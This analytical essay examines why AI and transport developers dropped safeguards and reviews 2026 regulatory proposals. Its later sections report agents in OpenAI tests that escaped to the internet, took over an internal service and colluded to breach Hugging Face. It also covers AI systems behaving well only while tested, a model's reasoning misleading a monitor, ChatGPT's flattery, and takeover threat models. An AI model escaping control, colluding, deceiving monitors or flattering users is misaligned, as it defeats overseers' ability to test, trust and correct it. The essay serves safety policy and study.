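| The developer relies on a person to step in | Uber, Boeing | |
| A measured result outweighs people's judgment | ChatGPT, Facebook | YouTube |
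| A rival is ahead or about to launch | Boeing | Uber, Bing, GPT-4o's first launch |
| Warnings do not reach the person who decides | Boeing, OpenAI's tests | Bing |
| Nobody is responsible for the particular danger | Uber, Anthropic's tests | Bing, ChatGPT, Grok |
| The harm falls mostly on outsiders | Uber, Grok, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests | Facebook, YouTube |

Suppose a test car brakes unnecessarily once a day but, without automatic braking, would hit someone once in five years. Its engineers would put up with more than 1,800 false alarms for each accident prevented, and might never know that the braking had prevented it. Uber's engineers were in roughly this position, and so was Facebook, which could quickly measure a fall in comments but had no comparable way to measure whether an election campaign had become less hostile.

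Only the two transport companies relied on a human backup, and both then made those people less able to help. Uber relied on its operator but removed the operator's colleague from the car, and Boeing relied on pilots but left MCAS out of their manual. Chatbots and feeds produce far too much for staff to check as it appears, so their developers never had this backup.

Boeing's records are the only ones that firmly connect competition to a missing safeguard, although competition gets much of the blame in public debate. Boeing wanted to match the Airbus A320neo without making airlines pay for simulator training. Microsoft launched its chatbot a day after Google announced Bard, but the timing alone proves little. The claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to beat Google comes from a lawsuit and press reports.

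Competition is also a better explanation for skipping slow or expensive safeguards than for skipping quick, cheap ones. It may lead a company to skip three months of testing, but it hardly explains why Boeing never sent a notice it had already written, or why Anthropic didn't check whether its tests were connected to the internet.

Lost warnings and gaps in responsibility are more widespread, and hiring safety staff does not remove them. Uber had nobody whose main job was safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had many such people, but the OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident never learned what one of the company's teams had seen in May 2026. Anthropic overlooked evaluations in its company-wide security effort.

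Unlike the other causes, harm to outsiders is not a reason managers give for dropping safeguards, but it weakens the motive to fix the other problems. None of the seven causes is a shortage of engineering skill, so a more skillful developer would not necessarily avoid them.

### Ignorance, calculation or drift

We cannot tell from these causes whether the people involved were unaware of the danger, weighed and accepted it, or gradually got used to it.

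Carlsmith distinguishes decision-makers' beliefs about a system from the costs and benefits they weigh, which helps to separate these explanations. Their beliefs depend on how hard they looked for problems, how closely their tests resembled real use, whether they had seen similar failures before, and whether the system misled them. The benefits they count include profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery and keeping up with a competitor. Some of these don't depend on the system being safe, since an unsafe product can earn money for a long time before it fails.

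A simple model shows how either part can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that a release is worth $B$ to its developer, and that with probability $p$ it causes a disaster costing everyone a total of $H$. The developer believes the probability is $q$ and expects to bear only a share $s$ of the cost. It goes ahead if

$$B > q \, s \, H.$$

Ignoring any benefit to other people, the release is a bad bet for society if its benefit to the developer, $B$, is less than the expected harm, $pH$, where $p$ is the true probability of a disaster and $H$ is the harm it would do. In an invented example, if the release is worth 100 million dollars and the true probability of a 50 billion dollar disaster is 1 percent, the expected harm is 500 million dollars, five times the benefit.

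| Developer | Believed probability | Share of cost borne | Expected cost it counts (millions of dollars) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, bears the full cost | 1% | 100% | 500 | Holds back |
| Accurate, bears little of the cost | 1% | 10% | 50 | Releases |
| Overconfident, bears the full cost | 0.1% | 100% | 50 | Releases |
| Overconfident, bears little of the cost | 0.1% | 10% | 5 | Releases |

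A developer that underestimates the danger may drop safeguards it should keep, even if it would pay for all the damage. A developer that judges the danger accurately but would pay for only a tenth of the damage can make the same mistake. Larger penalties fix the second developer's incentives, but they help with the first only if they lead it to investigate the danger more carefully.

Ignorance is a plausible explanation for Tay, whose designers apparently failed to foresee how users would abuse it, and for Anthropic's tests, which the company believed were isolated. It is a weaker explanation for most of the other cases, because somebody in the organization usually knew about the danger, though the person in charge may not have. Boeing's chief engineer on the MAX, for example, said he had never heard that MCAS relied on one sensor.

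Facebook's decision in 2020 comes closest to a deliberate trade-off, because Zuckerberg explicitly made the remedy conditional on its effect on engagement. Boeing's managers also cited cost and training when they turned down an engineer's airspeed check, and xAI apparently relaxed its rules on sexual content to attract users. But no document from these cases shows that anyone expected and accepted deaths or abuse. The people involved considered the safeguard's drawbacks but gave little attention to the harm that could result from going without it.

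### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the third explanation in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. She called it normalization of deviance, a process in which people come to see breaking a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her account and applies it to AI laboratories.

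The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for waiting, but managers overruled them. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters would fail.

Engineers had been recording damage to O-rings for years, but each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable. At first, somebody had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. According to Vaughan, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Her account therefore challenges the argument from developer competence, because neither skill nor good intentions prevented the disaster.

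A run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. If a practice has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each time, the chance of getting through 30 uses without one is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 55\%.$$

So an organization taking this risk will more likely than not have a perfect record after 30 uses. Such a record rules out only risks above about 10 percent per use, at the 95 percent confidence level.

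Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind the drift. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labor keeps information from the people who need it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. And regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

They illustrate these with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had become used to handling small faults informally. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor.

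In two of the more recent cases, tests went on because nobody had shown that they had to stop. Uber's managers decided they could do without a second operator while testing seemed to be going well. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May, let a test continue after an alert in June, and restarted the tests in July two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

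Gradual habituation explains the 737 MAX less well, although Barkett and colleagues chose it as one of their three examples. They are right that Boeing gave MCAS more power in steps and that the FAA had come to trust the company too much. But before the MAX entered service, Boeing had no long run of uneventful flights with MCAS that could have made its risks look normal. Pressure from the contract that made simulator training expensive for Boeing explains more, and that contract dates from 2011, before most of the warnings. Habituation is also a poor explanation for Grok, because xAI changed its rules deliberately and within a few months.

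The choice of disasters also limits what the theory can predict. Barkett and colleagues picked three of the most thoroughly investigated failures of the past half-century, and acknowledge that these show how drift works rather than how often it ends in disaster. An organization that noticed and corrected its drift would not have had a public inquiry. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in aviation, health care, rail, nuclear power, and oil and gas. The pattern therefore seems common in dangerous industries, but the review doesn't show what share of drifting organizations have a disaster.

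Barkett and colleagues admit they have no proof that AI laboratories are drifting. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen at a company that is learning from experience. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether a company's policy revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift.

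Zhu found that 75 percent of changes to safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, which suggests drift. The evidence would be stronger if someone compared the dates of those changes with those of rivals' launches.

No single explanation covers every case, and this matters for policy. The threat of a fine may deter a manager who is weighing a known risk against profit, but it has much less effect on someone who believes nothing is wrong.

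### Reasons to expect more care from frontier laboratories

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 already show that some of these causes act on frontier laboratories. It is harder to tell whether the laboratories would be more careful with a system that could cause a catastrophe.

The people who decide to release such a system would be among its victims, which distinguishes this case from pollution or an abusive chatbot. In the simple model, this raises the share of the harm they bear, but not to 100 percent, because a selfish decision-maker would still count only their own loss. Being at risk themselves also doesn't correct overconfidence, since people who don't believe their system is dangerous have no reason to fear it. Carlsmith adds that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery, especially when they thought the risk was small. Each release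 may also add only slightly to the total danger, so no single decision looks reckless.

Laboratories also employ people whose job is to worry about these dangers. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same, but acknowledge that this is hard to verify. OpenAI's decision to follow its own rule and slow down Astra is evidence against that argument.

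*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for optimism. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They describe how companies in American garment manufacturing, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the harm and customers couldn't judge the danger. Regulation ended this by making companies pay for the harm they caused. They think the same combination of markets and rules can handle most AI accidents.

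Their main example is self-driving cars. They compare four companies and find that the more careful ones did better in business:

- Waymo expanded slowly, had a strong reputation for safety, and leads the industry.
- Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and lost its license.
- Tesla, often accused of using its customers as testers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.
- Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its unit.

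Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause the difference in success. They give some of the credit to regulators, who imposed few rules but could revoke a license.

Cruise is good evidence for this view. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim about 20 feet to the curb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), Cruise paid a settlement of roughly $10 million, California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

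Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, however, and better technology could explain both Waymo's safety and its success. Uber's self-driving unit might have failed even if nobody had died, because its car could barely drive half a mile without a problem. Waymo has also learned imperfectly. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* notes that officials in Austin reported more cases of its cars passing stopped school buses after an earlier software fix. In all these cases, the penalty or correction came only after the cars had hurt or endangered people.

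Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Social media companies neglected the effects of their ranking software, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely even more on recommendations, and regulators responded slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference between social media and cars partly by how easily people can trace the harm. People can trace a crash directly to the company that built the car, but a bitter election campaign has many causes. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

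They are less worried about a catastrophe in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal. They argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot was told to fetch paper clips quickly and tried to steal them, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this prediction. OpenAI was still testing those agents and had not trusted them with important decisions, and it did change its methods after the breach. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect the dangerous races to be over how companies use AI rather than how they develop it, and these agents did their damage during development.

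They also say their optimism could prove wrong if the rewards for winning are so large that the usual pattern breaks down, or if one company becomes so powerful that its failure would harm everyone. They exclude military AI altogether. The journalist Derek Thompson paraphrases them as saying that new technologies normally go through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up. This is a reasonable reading of history, but it is reassuring only if society can survive that period.

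### Reasons to expect less care

Barkett and colleagues think that competition among AI laboratories has few precedents outside wartime, because rivalry between the United States and China adds to rivalry between companies. Carlsmith describes how such a race can escalate. A developer that would take more time if its lead were secure cuts its testing to stay ahead, and its competitors respond by cutting theirs.

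The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system and each had a 95 percent chance of handling it safely, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60 percent, assuming their mistakes are independent.

The cases support the argument about competition less than its prominence suggests, since only Boeing's records clearly tie a missing safeguard to a rival. The best evidence comes from what companies have said about their own policies. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because less careful rivals would continue, and Meta agreed to a one-hour default limit for teenagers only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar protections.

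Outside checks on frontier laboratories are weaker than those in aviation. A laboratory largely writes its own safety framework, runs its own tests and decides whether it has passed. Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking, but the agency could still ground the aircraft and draw on decades of accident investigations. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies. Oversight failed at Boeing despite the FAA's advantages, so there is little reason to expect weaker oversight to work for AI.

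Learning from accidents works only if the accidents are survivable. Bridges, planes and rockets became safe through many failures, each of which did limited damage. Carlsmith argues that a power-seeking AI system would be more like an engineered virus, because the harm could spread and become harder to stop. A laboratory storing a virus that could kill almost everyone would need much higher safety standards than any airline, and he finds the record of nuclear facilities and high-security biological laboratories far from comforting.

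Boeing, Uber, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all made important improvements after something had gone wrong, and Boeing did so only after two crashes. If the first serious failure were a catastrophe, such improvements would come too late. Barkett and colleagues add that investigators might be unable to work out what had happened.

Testing may also be less informative for AI than for other machines, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might behave better when it is being inspected. Carlsmith gives an example from computer simulations in which digital organisms copied themselves and evolved. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast they reproduced, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and resume afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to reproduce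 quickly only some of the time, so some still passed.

Unlike the organisms in that simulation, a capable AI system might understand what a test is. If it also had a goal that its developers would reject, behaving well until release would help it reach that goal. Carlsmith therefore worries about a system that passes every test and is extremely useful, because even a fairly careful company would find it hard not to release it. He doesn't expect anyone to release a system that is obviously unsafe.

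Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 gives this view mixed support, since the model's reasoning misled one kind of monitor but live monitors caught the behavior. Monitors help only if a developer has installed them and someone responds. At OpenAI, the failures were in installing monitors or responding to them.

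### Human failings and AI takeover

Almost every safeguard in these cases was missing because of something people did or failed to do. One possible conclusion is that society should concentrate on careless, overconfident and greedy people instead of worrying about machines taking over. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. They reconstruct it from statements in the popular media:

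1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger.
3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but don't think the conclusion follows. Researchers working separately might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their work. A defender could call the failure to foresee the combination a human failing, but if every harm from technology counts as one, the argument's first step is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

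They also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough. Leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

The most important objection is that people may need to study takeover to know which failings matter. The Hugging Face breach supports this. OpenAI's staff made ordinary mistakes, such as letting a suspicious test continue and not sharing what they knew, but they would have been less likely to make them if they had taken seriously the possibility that hundreds of agents would secretly cooperate and break out of a test. Anthropic's staff likewise seem to have overlooked that a test could itself be dangerous.

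The cases are a good reason to improve management at AI laboratories, but not a good reason to neglect the study of how AI systems might escape control.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long opposed slowing AI development but changed his mind in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and he feared that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He writes that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

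Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider international agreement.

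In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei proposed in November that US law require five things: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules (quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

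*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills put forward by members of Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast models improve. A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

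These proposals address some causes of missing safeguards much better than others:

| Cause | Proposal that addresses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily nuisance, rare harm | Binding safety standards (SAFE) | Regulators must know which safeguards to require |
| Reliance on a person | Required levels of human oversight (SAFE) | The person may stop paying attention |
| Measured results over judgment | Written answers to staff objections (Barkett and colleagues) | Not among the main provisions of the bills |
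| A rival's launch | Limits on the pace of progress for all companies (Amodei, SAFE) | Does not bind developers abroad |
| Lost warnings | Evaluators inside companies (Amodei, SAFE) | They need independence and someone to report to |
| Nobody responsible | Required risk assessments (Amodei) | A company can assess the wrong risks |
| Harm to outsiders | Liability for what a model does to third parties (SAFE) | A company cannot pay for a catastrophe |

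Evaluators inside companies are the most promising of these, because they could learn and combine what different teams know. The idea can fail, as at Boeing, where the FAA's representatives were company employees and apparently did not pass on what they knew about MCAS. The evaluators Amodei proposes would come from outside the company, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the evaluating.

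Companies might still choose lenient evaluators. To prevent this, Anthropic's policy framework proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls on governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have enough funding and access.

The same framework would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents. OpenAI opened its internal incident on July 5, so its report would have been due on July 20, a week after the breach and too late to protect Hugging Face. Prompt reporting would help other laboratories more, since Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

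A rule requiring human oversight could repeat Uber's and Boeing's mistake if it only assigns a person to watch a mostly reliable system. The rule would work better if it also required a second safeguard that doesn't depend on that person's attention.

Critics doubt that Anthropic is willing to slow down enough. Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is so inadequate he is nearly speechless.

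Two weeks could be enough to find an obvious fault, but a waiting period is useful only if people spend it looking for the right problems. Bing's users discovered its hostile replies within days, and OpenAI recognized ChatGPT's flattery over a weekend, but Anthropic's open internet connection went unnoticed for about six months.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls that essay a step in the right direction, but wants the United States to pause AI research and seek an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, domestic laws alone can't solve the problem of competition.

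Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei asked for more in an essay the following month, but a company has an interest in how strictly it is regulated.

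The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face about seven weeks after the first known warning.

Laboratories could adopt some remedies without waiting for Congress. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to someone who isn't responsible for launches, that safety staff have the power to stop a launch, and that managers answer every safety objection in writing. They also want developers to show that a system is safe before each wider release, instead of releasing it unless somebody proves it dangerous. These steps cost little compared with training a model. Under the rule on written answers, a manager at OpenAI would have had to explain why good user ratings were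 a sufficient answer to testers' doubts before the company released its flattering update in April 2025.
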